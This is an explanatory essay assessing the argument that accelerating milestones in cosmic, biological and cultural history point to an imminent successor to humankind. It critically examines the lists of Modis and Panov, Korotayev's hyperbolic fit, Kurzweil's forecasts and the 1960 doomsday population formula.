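# Is accelerating cultural and technological change a form of evolution that could produce a successor to humankind?

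## What is the argument that evolution is speeding up towards a successor?

Writers on the long history of life and humanity often pick out a few events as great transitions, or milestones, such as the origin of life, the appearance of the first hominids (humans and their extinct upright-walking relatives), the beginning of farming and the scientific revolution. They do not agree on which events qualify, but on most lists the recent milestones are much closer together than the early ones. Since the early twentieth century, a number of historians, biologists, physicists and novelists have taken this pattern as a sign of a single process that is speeding up. Some of them make the telescoping argument, which is that because the intervals between milestones keep shrinking, another milestone, and a successor to present-day humanity, will come soon.

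A short version of the argument appears in *Waking Life* (2001), Richard Linklater's animated film made up largely of conversations about philosophy. The scene-by-scene guide *Buddhists, Existentialists and Situationists* identifies the speaker as Eamonn Healy, a chemistry professor. In the transcript published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Healy lists six time scales: two billion years for life, six million for the hominid, 100,000 for mankind in its present form, 10,000 for agriculture, 400 for the scientific revolution and 150 for the industrial revolution. He calls this the telescoping of evolutionary time and concludes that the next stage should appear "within our lifetime, within this generation".

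Healy also predicts that the next stage will grow out of digital information, by which he means artificial intelligence (AI), and analog information, by which he means molecular biology and the cloning of organisms. Neurobiology joins the two to produce a "neo-human" with a new individuality and a new consciousness. This new intelligence then becomes the input to the next cycle, so evolution speeds up again. Healy expects the forms in this new evolution to support each other, whereas in the old evolution one form died while another grew and dominated. He also expects truth, loyalty, justice and freedom to replace war and predation, but gives no mechanism for this moral improvement.

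The speech relies on two largely independent arguments, one based on a pattern in dates and the other on a feedback loop in which intelligence improves the means of making more intelligence. Showing that the dates form no pattern would therefore not refute the feedback argument.

### The premises

Healy skips most of the steps between his dates and his conclusion. The full argument needs six premises, and a different question tests each one.

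1. The intervals between milestones shrink. Do they shrink on any reasonable list, or only on lists that favour recent events?
2. The stages belong to one process. Does some common measure, such as population or economic output, accelerate through several of them?
3. That process is evolution. Do beliefs, skills and tools vary, pass from person to person and spread selectively, in the way that genes do?
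4. The process now runs through culture faster than through genes. How do the measured rates compare, and what could make the cultural rate rise?
5. The acceleration will continue. Is the pace of change still rising today?
6. The next product will be a successor. Are human groups, altered humans or machines on the way to becoming one?

The argument needs all six, but for different reasons. If the intervals do not shrink, the argument no longer supports expecting a successor soon, though one might still arise some other way. If the pace is rising but no successor is forming, ordinary history is only moving faster.

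### Two kinds of inheritance

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. In the lecture *Life in the Universe*, the physicist Stephen Hawking (1996) explained that DNA copies itself with occasional random errors. Many errors do harm and die out, others make no difference, and a few spread because they help the species survive.

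Organisms learn nothing from their environment in this process. The immunologist Peter Medawar illustrated this in *The Future of Man*, a 1959 lecture, with bacteria that live with an antibacterial drug and often acquire the ability to break it down. Bacteriologists used to call this "training". But according to Medawar, a bacterium can make only the enzymes that its genes already allow, and the drug merely brings out a capacity that some members of the population had from the start. He compared organisms to jukeboxes, in which pressing a button selects a record that is already inside the machine. A gramophone, by contrast, plays whatever record someone puts on it, and the brain was the one organ Medawar knew of that works this way.

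People can also pass on what they learn, which creates a second system of inheritance beside the genetic one. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he built through work, but he can teach them his trade. Medawar therefore called the newer system Lamarckian, after the false theory that organisms biologically inherit traits their parents acquired during life. He borrowed the demographer Alfred Lotka's terms "endosomatic" (internal) for genetic heredity and "exosomatic" (external) for tradition. Researchers now use the term "cultural evolution" for change over time in socially learned beliefs, skills and artefacts, which they study as a process of variation, transmission and selection.

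Medawar proposed that a hereditary system evolves when the instructions passed from one individual to another change systematically over time. By that definition culture clearly evolves, and he was willing to call cultural change biological too. But when he asked what lessons follow from the resemblance, he answered "almost none". He thought the similarities were shallow and the important lessons lay in the differences. In particular, he rejected the idea that forces beyond human control impose a direction on social change.

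This is a problem for the telescoping argument. A definition broad enough to cover both genes and culture makes the third premise true almost by definition, but it gives no reason to think that a trend in one will carry over into the other. An acceleration that depends on culture can also go into reverse. Medawar pointed out in *Technology and Evolution* that genetic evolution could in principle run backwards but almost never would, whereas a society can lose everything that tradition has built up if one generation fails to pass it on.

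### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Acceleration" can refer to two patterns of growth with very different consequences. One is exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. The American historian Henry Adams gave a steamship example in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter reproduced in *In Comparison*, notes for a film screening at the art centre Yale Union. He observed that a traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower. He halved the figure for every ten years back in time and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. Seven doublings in seventy years multiply the power by 128. Each decade adds more power than the one before, but the curve never reaches infinity.

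In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so doubling times shrink. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, growing at 1.25 percent a year, and its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size. It reaches 2 after 40 years. By then it is growing at 2.5 percent a year, so it needs only 20 more years to reach 4, then 10 to reach 8 and 5 to reach 16. The sum 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 and so on never exceeds 80, so infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. The table compares this quantity with an exponential one that doubles every 40 years.

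| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 70 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 79 | 3.9 | 80 |
| 80 | 4 | no finite value |

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = rx, where r is a constant. The simplest hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = x²/C, with the solution x = C/(T − t). In the example, both C and T are 80. The date T is the mathematical singularity, when the hyperbolic formula gives an infinite value. No population or economy can be infinite, so growth must stop following this formula before T, and the formula does not predict what happens instead.

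The distinction matters because steady exponential growth doubles at even intervals, so no date stands out from the others. To predict a date from an exponential trend, a forecaster must add a threshold from elsewhere, such as the computing power of a human brain.

### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

Adams was among the first to put dates on the acceleration. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he thought a similar law held, ever more faintly, back into prehistory. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated January 1, 1909, and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years is followed by a mechanical phase of 300 years,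 from 1600 to 1900, then an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four. Thought then reaches the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

Both dates have passed. The rule's deeper fault is that its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. Counted in months, the electric phase would have ended in 1905, four years before Adams finished the essay. He offered the law of squares as a convenient figure rather than a finding, and he said in the earlier chapter that other formulas would do as well. He also left "the processes of evolution" to evolutionists, so his version includes acceleration and an approaching limit without any claim that biology and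 history are one process.

That claim was central to the biologist Julian Huxley. *Scientific Humanisms and the Anthropocene* (Sommer, 2020) describes his grand narrative, in which evolution crossed one threshold from the inorganic to the biological and another from the biological to the human, or "psychosocial", phase. To illustrate the speed of the latest phase, Humanists UK note that double-entry bookkeeping took more than a hundred years to spread throughout Europe, whereas an idea can now travel round the world over the internet. This example doesn't show how fast ideas improve. Unlike Adams, Huxley drew a practical conclusion. In *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), he compared man to someone suddenly appointed "managing director" of the business of evolution and unable to refuse the job.

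In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) shifted the argument's emphasis from dates to mechanism. He argued that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try out variations in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He credited part of the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of technological progress approaching an "essential singularity", and part to I. J. Good, who had described in the 1960s how a machine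 able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the point at which existing models of the future stop working. Unlike a mathematical singularity, it does not require anything to become infinite. He also wrote that if the Singularity did not happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress.

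In a 1996 lecture, Hawking arranged all of this into phases. A Darwinian phase of about three and a half billion years produced beings with language. An "external transmission" phase of some ten thousand years followed, in which the record that mattered was in books. He guessed that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits (yes-or-no answers) over several million years, or about one bit a year. New books in English, at 50,000 a year and two million bits each, add up to a hundred billion bits a year. He conceded that most of this is garbage but still thought that useful knowledge accumulates millions of times faster than useful information in DNA. The comparison is rough because it compares printed text with genetic changes that had already survived selection.

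Nobody can master more than a small corner of human knowledge, and Hawking thought its exponential growth over the past three hundred years could not continue for long. He still expected acceleration, but from a different source. In a third phase, which he thought was beginning, people would redesign their own DNA and improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the idea today. His "law of accelerating returns", the title of a 2001 essay and a theme of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), holds that technology improves exponentially, and he has drawn charts of milestones to extend the pattern back to the origin of life. John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) reviews his forecasts, including one that by 2029 researchers will have built an AI that can pass as human,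 on which Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil judged that 89 of the 108 predictions he published in 1999 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 were essentially correct. Rennie found many of the predictions so full of loopholes that they bordered on the unfalsifiable. Kurzweil's score for himself is therefore weak evidence for his law.

### Three senses of "successor"

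A successor is a population that takes humanity's place, and the predictions above describe at least three different kinds.

The successor could be a larger whole made up of humans, as an animal is made up of cells. One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. He also suggested regarding a well-organised team of people on a computer network as a "combination organism". Humans would go on living and reproducing inside such a successor, though perhaps no longer on their own behalf.

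The successor could be a population of altered descendants. Huxley (1957) called the hope for this "transhumanism", which he described as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Hawking's self-designing humans would be such descendants, and two more of Vinge's routes would also produce them, biological improvement of the intellect and very close links between people and computers.

The successor could also be a separate lineage that displaces humans. Samuel Butler raised this idea in the nineteenth century, and the roboticist Hans Moravec developed it in the twentieth. Vinge's remaining route, computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, could lead to such a lineage. Hawking imagined machines that travel to other stars, mine material there and build more of themselves. He thought they might eventually replace DNA-based life, just as DNA may have replaced some earlier form.

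Healy's neo-human does not fit neatly under any one of these. It joins AI to a cloned organism, which suggests an altered descendant, but Healy also speaks of a "mutually supportive, noncompetitive grouping", which sounds more like a larger whole. He rules out only displacement, without giving an argument. Hawking was less hopeful even about descendants. He said that once improved humans appear, the unimproved ones will be unable to compete and will presumably "die out, or become unimportant".

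## Do the intervals between great transitions really shrink?

Healy's six time scales fall steeply, from two billion years to 150, but they are ages before the present, which fall in any chronological list. Six events spaced evenly across two billion years would have ages of 2,000, 1,667, 1,333, 1,000, 667 and 333 million years, with no acceleration. The telescoping argument is about the intervals between events, found by subtracting each age from the one before it. The table gives these intervals for Healy's figures and then for dates closer to those in use today. The revised dates put the origin of life at four billion years ago and that of *Homo sapiens* at 300,000 years ago, and start the scientific revolution with Copernicus's book of 1543 and the industrial revolution in the 1760s.

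| Stage | Healy's age (years) | Interval to next stage | Revised age (years) | Interval to next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 2 billion | 1.99 billion | 4 billion | 3.99 billion |
| Hominids | 6 million | 5.9 million | 6 million | 5.7 million |
| Modern humans | 100,000 | 90,000 | 300,000 | 289,000 |
| Agriculture | 10,000 | 9,600 | 11,000 | 10,500 |
| Scientific revolution | 400 | 250 | 480 | 220 |
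| Industrial revolution | 150 | unfinished, at least 150 | 260 | unfinished, at least 260 |

Healy's intervals do shrink, but very unevenly. Dividing each completed interval by the one after it gives ratios of about 338, 66, 9 and 38. If the ratio were constant, a forecaster could calculate the next interval from the last one. With even the smallest ratio, 9, the industrial stage would have ended after about 27 years, in the late 1870s, but it had already lasted 150 years when the film came out.

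The revised dates make the problem worse. They put the industrial revolution about 220 years after the scientific revolution, and the industrial stage has already lasted about 260 years, so the intervals on this list have stopped shrinking. A defender can restore the pattern by adding a milestone such as electricity or the computer, and few people would object to either. But the list is a poor test of the argument if an author can repair it this easily.

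### The lists of Modis, Kurzweil and Panov

Others have used longer lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2002) collected thirteen sets of turning points. His sources included the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a museum timeline, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis grouped events from different sets that fell close together and averaged their dates, which produced 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

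He then used the intervals to measure complexity. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. He assumed that all 28 milestones are about equally important, so the complexity each one adds is 1 divided by the interval after it. A milestone followed by 50 quiet years therefore adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by 500. The calculation doesn't measure complexity independently, so a finding that complexity is accelerating only restates that the intervals shrink.

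Kurzweil used Modis's data in the opening charts of *The Singularity Is Near*. They plot the age of each event against the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

Meanwhile, in Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov was compiling his own list of about 20 "biospheric revolutions", which he presented in 2003. Andrey Korotayev compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He works in "big history", which treats the history of the cosmos, life and humanity as one subject. The table pairs milestones with similar dates and leaves out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil did. Modis dates his milestones in years before 2000.

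| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| 10 billion: Milky Way, first stars | |
| 4 billion: life, the Earth | 4 billion: life |
| 2 billion: cells with nuclei, sex, atmospheric oxygen | 1.5 billion: oxygen crisis |
| 1 billion: multicellular life | |
| 430 million: Cambrian explosion, land plants, reptiles | 590–510 million: Cambrian explosion |
| 210 million: first mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 235 million: reptiles dominate the land |
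| 139 million: flowering plants | |
| 54.6 million: asteroid collision, first primates | 66 million: mammals replace dinosaurs |
| 28.5 million: first hominids | 25–20 million: apes diversify |
| 16.5 million: first orangutans | |
| 5.1 million: humans and chimpanzees diverge | 4.4 million: first hominids |
| 2.2 million: stone tools | 2–1.6 million: stone tools |
| 555,000: *Homo sapiens* | 700,000–600,000: fire |
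| 325,000: domestication of fire | 400,000: standardised stone tools |
| 200,000: human DNA types diverge | |
| 105,700: modern humans, burial | 150,000–100,000: Neanderthal culture, burial |
| 35,800: rock art | 40,000: advanced hunting tools, art |
| 19,200: techniques for starting fire | |
| 11,000: agriculture | 12,000–9,000: agriculture |
| 4,907: wheel, writing | 4000–3000 BC: states, writing |
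| 2,437: democracy, Buddha | 800–500 BC: empires, Socrates, Buddha |
| 1,440: zero, fall of Rome | 400–630 AD: start of the Middle Ages |
| 539: Renaissance, printing | 1450–1550: printing, manufacture |
| 225: steam engine, political revolutions | 1830–1840: mechanised industry, telegraph |
| 100: modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | |
| 50: DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950: information revolution |
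| 5: internet, human genome | 1991: collapse of the communist bloc |

Some of the dates are imprecise. Because Modis averaged the dates in each cluster, he places the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs more than ten million years too late. His 2024 paper also swaps two entries, putting agriculture at 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire at 11,000. Korotayev found the same date for agriculture in an earlier article and took it for a misprint. The swap doesn't affect the calculations that follow, because they use only the dates and not the events.

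On both lists, almost every interval is shorter than the one before it. Modis's 27 milestones here give 25 comparisons between consecutive intervals, and only one interval is longer than the one before it. That interval is the 84 million years after the first flowering plants, which followed one of 71 million years. Panov's list, using the midpoints of his ranges, also has one such exception, in 18 comparisons.

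### Korotayev's formula

Kurzweil had plotted the time to the next event. Panov turned this upside down and plotted the rate, which is 1 divided by the interval. An interval of 50 years, for example, is a rate of 0.02 milestones a year. Korotayev did the same with Modis's dates. He then looked for the end date, and the curve leading up to it, that matched the rates best. For Modis's list he obtained

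rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where *t* is the calendar year. R squared, the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, was 0.999, and 1 would be a perfect match. Panov's list gave 1.886 / (2027 − t), also with an R squared of 0.999. Korotayev had allowed the bottom of the fraction to carry any exponent. The best values were 1.003 and 1.01, so close to 1 that he dropped them.

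The formula gives a rate of about one milestone per billion years at two billion years before 2029, one per thousand years at 2,000 years before, and one per century at 200 years before. It has the same form as the hyperbolic curve described earlier, C/(T − t), with its mathematical singularity at 2029.

Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, and Korotayev says he is mistaken. They disagree partly about whether to measure the growth by milestone or by year. On these lists each interval is very roughly half the one before, so the rate about doubles with every milestone and looks exponential when measured by milestone. Measured by year, the doublings come ever closer together, so the growth is hyperbolic. Modis also plots his data against milestone number rather than year, so the trend he calls exponential implies an end date too.

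### What the formula predicts

Dividing 1 by the rate turns the formula back into intervals. The wait for the next milestone is the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054, or about 49 percent of the time left. In 2000 there were 29 years left, so the next milestone was due about 14 years later, in 2014. Others follow in about 2021, 2025, 2027 and 2028, and the fourteenth would come about a day before the 2029 endpoint.

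By the end of 2025 there should have been three milestones. This is hard to check because neither list comes with a test for what counts as one. In a 2024 paper, Modis reported that an exponential extrapolation of his own data predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and judged that none had happened. In a 2025 paper, he counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. Checking is also difficult because Modis bundles events together. The milestone he dates to 50 years ago covers the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik, which span 1939 to 1957. Bundles 18 years wide are too coarse to distinguish a milestone in 2021 from one in 2025.

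The blogger Kevin Drum noticed the same problem in 2005. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he complained that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the previous month, he found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart of this type, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot run into the future. He said the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past, and that forecasts need an ordinary calendar axis. This answers Drum, but if the line can't be extended, the milestones give no date for the next transition, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 has to rest on other trends, mainly in computing.

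Modis also objected to how Kurzweil used his data. In a hostile review, *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he wrote that he had looked for independent sources without much success. By then he counted fourteen sets, two of which were not independent. Boyer had supplied one without dates, so Modis added them, and the other consisted of Modis's own guesses. He said the remaining twelve sets had heavily biased both. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's set covered the whole period with its own dates, while the specialists' sets each covered part of it. Kurzweil then added Modis's average of thirteen sets as if it were another source, and claimed fifteen independent ones. Modis admits he stopped reading Kurzweil's book around page 150, but he is the best available witness to the history of his own data.

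He also objected to Kurzweil's use of R squared as a mark of quality, and drew a line that clearly missed the trend of the data but still had an R squared of 1.000. Another reason for caution is that the milestones' ages range from ten billion years to five years, a span of more than nine powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale that long, an error of a factor of two in an interval is hardly visible.

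### A list made from the digits of pi

A simple way to judge a fit of 0.999 is to repeat the calculation on random dates. Suppose we place 20 events on a logarithmic scale from ten years ago to ten billion years ago, using the decimals of π as random numbers because anyone can look them up. In groups of three, the decimals begin 141, 592, 653, 589, and each group marks a position in thousandths of the scale's length. Position 141 is 186 years ago, and position 592 is 2.1 million years ago.

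The first 20 groups give events at 5.8 billion, 3.1 billion, 900 million, 240 million, 137 million, 7.5 million, 6.1 million, 2.1 million, 2.0 million, 330,000, 144,000, 39,000, 28,000, 24,000, 3,200, 1,400, 590, 330, 186 and 88 years ago. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of rate and age gives an exponent of 1.01 and an R squared of 0.985. Modis, however, averaged events that were close together. Merging neighbouring events whose ages differ by less than a third leaves 16 milestones and raises R squared to 0.998.

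| List | Exponent | R squared | Intervals longer than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 1.003 | 0.999 | 1 in 25 |
| Panov | 1.01 | 0.999 | 1 in 18 |
| Digits of π | 1.01 | 0.985 | 4 in 18 |
| Digits of π, neighbours merged | 1.01 | 0.998 | 1 in 14 |

Even spacing on a logarithmic scale helps explain this result, because it makes each event's age a fixed fraction of the age of the one before. If that fraction is a half, the interval after an event is half its age, and the rate is 2 divided by the age. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with the present in place of 2029. The random list scatters around the same line, and merging neighbouring events removes most of the scatter.

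History may still have speeded up, since events that really do crowd towards the present will also be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. But once a list has that spacing, the hyperbola, the exponent near 1 and the high R squared follow automatically, so they are no extra evidence for a law of evolution. The spacing itself still needs explaining, and it could come from history or from the people who made the lists.

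### How memory could produce the pattern

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006*, a survey of the history of AI, made his own list and then gave a reason to distrust it. He counted back from an end point around 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, and found a major development each time the distance halved. On his list, modern humans leave Africa 512 lifetimes before that end point, farming begins at 128, and writing at 64. The industrial revolution based on electricity and combustion engines comes at 2, and the personal computer and the World Wide Web at one half. He estimated the errors at not much more than ten percent.

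The match depends on grouping events loosely. He places the Mongol Empire, Chinese voyages of exploration, guns, the Renaissance, European printing, the Reformation and the beginning of the scientific revolution at eight lifetimes before 2040, which is the year 1400. A ten percent margin on eight lifetimes is 64 years, but the Reformation began in 1517, 117 years after 1400.

Schmidhuber told readers to treat the list skeptically. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the end point, so he might have picked out patterns that suited him. He also suggested that individual memories and societies' history books may both follow a general rule, in which equal space goes to longer and longer periods further back in time. The abstract of his *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* raises the same possibility.

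A world history might have one chapter on the past 50 years, one on the 150 years before that, one on the preceding few centuries, one on antiquity and one on all of prehistory. A reader who takes one or two milestones from each chapter will get a list spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and would get much the same list whether or not important events had become more frequent.

If this explanation is right, people at any date should find history converging on a time close to their own, and Schmidhuber thought this might be why there have always been plenty of prophets of an imminent end. Some of the calculations fit this explanation. In 1909 Henry Adams calculated that thought would reach its limit in 1921. Panov first presented his results in November 2003, and his method put the singularity of his series in 2004.

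Modis has raised the same doubt about his own milestones. In a passage published in 2012 and reprinted in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in the future will know what Facebook or the internet was. If events lose importance merely by receding into the past, a singularity will always seem close, and its date has no meaning.

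The bundled milestones in the lists show this loss of detail. Modis's milestone of 430 million years ago includes the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees and reptiles, which appeared over roughly 200 million years. His milestone of 50 years ago covers 18 years. Both combine events that are close together relative to their age, which builds logarithmic spacing into the list. Splitting the recent bundle into its parts would raise the rate for the mid-twentieth century about tenfold, and splitting the Cambrian bundle would raise the ancient rate as well. Compilers have no natural unit for deciding where one milestone ends and the next begins.

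The lists also narrow their subject as they approach the present, from the whole biosphere to primates, apes and human ancestors, and finally to a few civilisations. Modis counts the first orangutans as a milestone, but nothing in the last 100 million years of insect, fish or plant evolution. He accepts that his selection takes a human point of view and argues that this is the view that counts. Narrowing the subject adds detail near the present, which weakens an argument about a single process running through all of evolution, though it may be reasonable in a history of humanity.

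In early cosmic history, the intervals between transitions grew. Atomic nuclei formed within minutes of the Big Bang, whole atoms after about 380,000 years and the first stars after roughly a hundred million years. Modis avoids this problem by counting the Big Bang "and associated processes" as one milestone. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) treats the first few billion years of the universe as a separate, decelerating pattern. Not every biological sequence speeds up either. The palaeontologist Jean Chaline fitted both accelerating and decelerating patterns to evolutionary leaps in groups that include dinosaurs, horses and rodents, according to *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (Vidal 2009).

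### Do independent lists confirm the pattern?

Korotayev knew most of these objections. He writes that he seriously doubted the calculations when he first saw them, and that he still has many complaints about the choice, description and dating of the milestones. He changed his mind because the curves fitted to Modis's and Panov's lists are almost identical, with end dates two years apart. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources, and Panov worked in Moscow, mostly from Russian ones. Neither knew of the other, and Korotayev found no source that both had used in their original lists. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists, and they have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. The end date also matches that of a formula for world population published in 1960, though Korotayev grants that this involves a good deal of coincidence.

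The agreement rules out some explanations, since one man's eccentric choices could not have produced both curves and neither Modis nor Panov had fitted this formula himself. But they could have had the same habits even if they used different sources. Both were physicists writing around 2000, both worked back from their own time using general histories and encyclopaedias, and both settled on between 20 and 30 events. If such histories everywhere give less space per year to earlier periods, lists drawn from them will agree even when one is compiled in Geneva and the other in Moscow.

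The differences between the lists also support the critics. If two compilers choose mostly different events from a span of hundreds of millions of years and still get the same curve, the curve does not depend much on which events they choose, as the memory explanation predicts. The list made from the digits of π shares no events with either of them and has the same exponent.

Korotayev is also impressed that the constants on top of the fraction, 2.054 and 1.886, are so similar. But these constants mostly reflect how many milestones a compiler includes. Spreading 27 events evenly over Modis's logarithmic range gives a constant of about 1.8. Half as many events would give about 1.2, and twice as many about 3.

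Each interval on Modis's list implies its own end date, found by multiplying the interval by 2.054 and adding the result to the year in which it began. That date is 2166 for the interval that starts with writing, 1611 for Greek democracy, 2411 for the fall of Rome and 2106 for the Renaissance. The three intervals since 1775 give 2032, 2003 and 2042. The date of 2029 therefore depends mainly on those three, and the lists are least independent for recent history. From farming onwards, each of Panov's milestones has a rough counterpart on Modis's list, usually with a similar date.

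Other fitting methods give other dates. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), the physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto derive the hyperbola from a model in which new things arise by combining existing ones. For Modis's list, they get a date of 2058, give or take 18 years. But they count his ages back from 2020, while he counted from 2000. Correcting this moves their date to 2038.

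| List | Fitted by | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis (exponential trend) | about 2021 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 (2038 if corrected) |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |

A spread of a few decades is tiny for a process that supposedly began four billion years ago, but it matters to someone asking whether a successor will arrive within a lifetime. The earliest forecast in that range has already failed, and nobody can test the latest for another generation. Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable estimate is almost impossible because the result depends so strongly on the last event in the data.

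### Take-off or turning point

Even those who accept the curve disagree about what happens at its end. Kurzweil expects a take-off, in which machines make technology advance faster than unaided humans can follow. The Russian big historian Akop Nazaretyan also took the curve literally and wrote that it turns vertical around the middle of this century. Korotayev replied that no published calculation gave that date, and that Panov's had given 2004. Panov soon began studying how scientific and technological growth slows down.

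Korotayev reads the end date as a turning point and expects a long slowdown instead of an explosion. He draws a parallel with world population, which followed a similar curve until growth began to fall behind it in the early 1970s. He thinks evolution on the largest scale likewise began to slow some decades before the end date.

The milestones give little support to this, because both lists stop around 2000. Bellina and colleagues add that the mathematics includes nothing that would cause a slowdown, such as limited resources, so the end date cannot mark the start of a slowdown. They also point out that the infinity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. When they move forward one milestone at a time, they get new milestones in 2045 and 2065. The second falls after their singularity date of 2058, and nothing special happens in between.

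Modis reached the turning point differently. He holds that all natural growth follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, rises fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. His fit puts the midpoint around 1990 and the next milestones in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. He has revised this forecast too, and after counting AI as a milestone in 2025, he now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026) still holds that complexity may be at its peak and that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow.

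Modis also disputed Kurzweil's claim that the present is near the "knee" of the curve, where growth begins to look explosive. He showed that an exponential curve has no such point, because the apparent knee moves when the vertical scale changes. He then supposed that the knee was real and looked at cases with a known or expected ceiling, including American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip. The knee in these cases came at between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling, so Kurzweil's trends should grow less than a hundredfold from here. This is a rough estimate from a few examples, and Modis chose the position of the knee in each.

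A further milestone would not have to be a successor to humankind. Boyer added two future milestones to the set he gave Modis. In the first, human activities devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear while evolution continues. Modis has suggested that the milestone of 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology, and the one after it teleportation or the creation of life. The same dates fit all of these events because the curve contains no information about what the next event will be.

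The milestones also don't show whether change will keep accelerating or start to slow. David LePoire observes in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* that Modis's data could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. Modis himself reports that the two curves fit about equally well except at the last data point, the 45 years between the 1950 milestone and the internet. His exponential trend implies a wait of about 29 years, which would put a milestone in 1979. The personal computer reached the public in the late 1970s, so adding it to the list would remove most of the evidence for a slowdown.

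## Do population and economic output show the same acceleration?

Counts of people, or of goods and services, are a fairer test of the telescoping argument than the milestone lists, because they depend much less on judgement than the compilers' choices of what was important. A person counts as one in both 1000 BC and AD 2000, so nobody can steepen the curve by grouping early people more coarsely than later ones. A later census can also prove a population forecast wrong.

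Population and economic output are still an incomplete test because they cover only humans. Even a perfect curve would connect farming, science and industry, but not the origin of life or the first animals. Also, nobody counted most of the world's people before the twentieth century, so earlier totals are estimates, and those for prehistory are little better than guesses.

### The 1960 formula

The best-known formula for world population reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested that human population growth might speed up as the population gets larger. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a large population might act like a single player in a game against nature, and more people would make the coalition stronger. This differs from the usual view that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle,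 which multiply until they run short of food and then level off in number.

In the simplest case this is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, with a growth rate of N/C, where N is the population and C is a constant. The number of people added each year is then

dN/dt = N²/C.

Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²)(dN/dt) = 1/C. The left side is the rate of change of 1/N with its sign reversed, so 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. Anything that falls in a straight line reaches zero at some date T, which is the mathematical singularity. Until then 1/N = (T − t)/C, and turning both sides over gives

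N = C/(T − t).

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a version of the formula with an adjustable exponent on the denominator to 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best exponent was 0.990, close enough to 1 for the simple version to hold. C was about 180 billion person-years, so a population of one billion should grow by about 0.56 percent a year and a population of three billion by about 1.7 percent. The end date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years.

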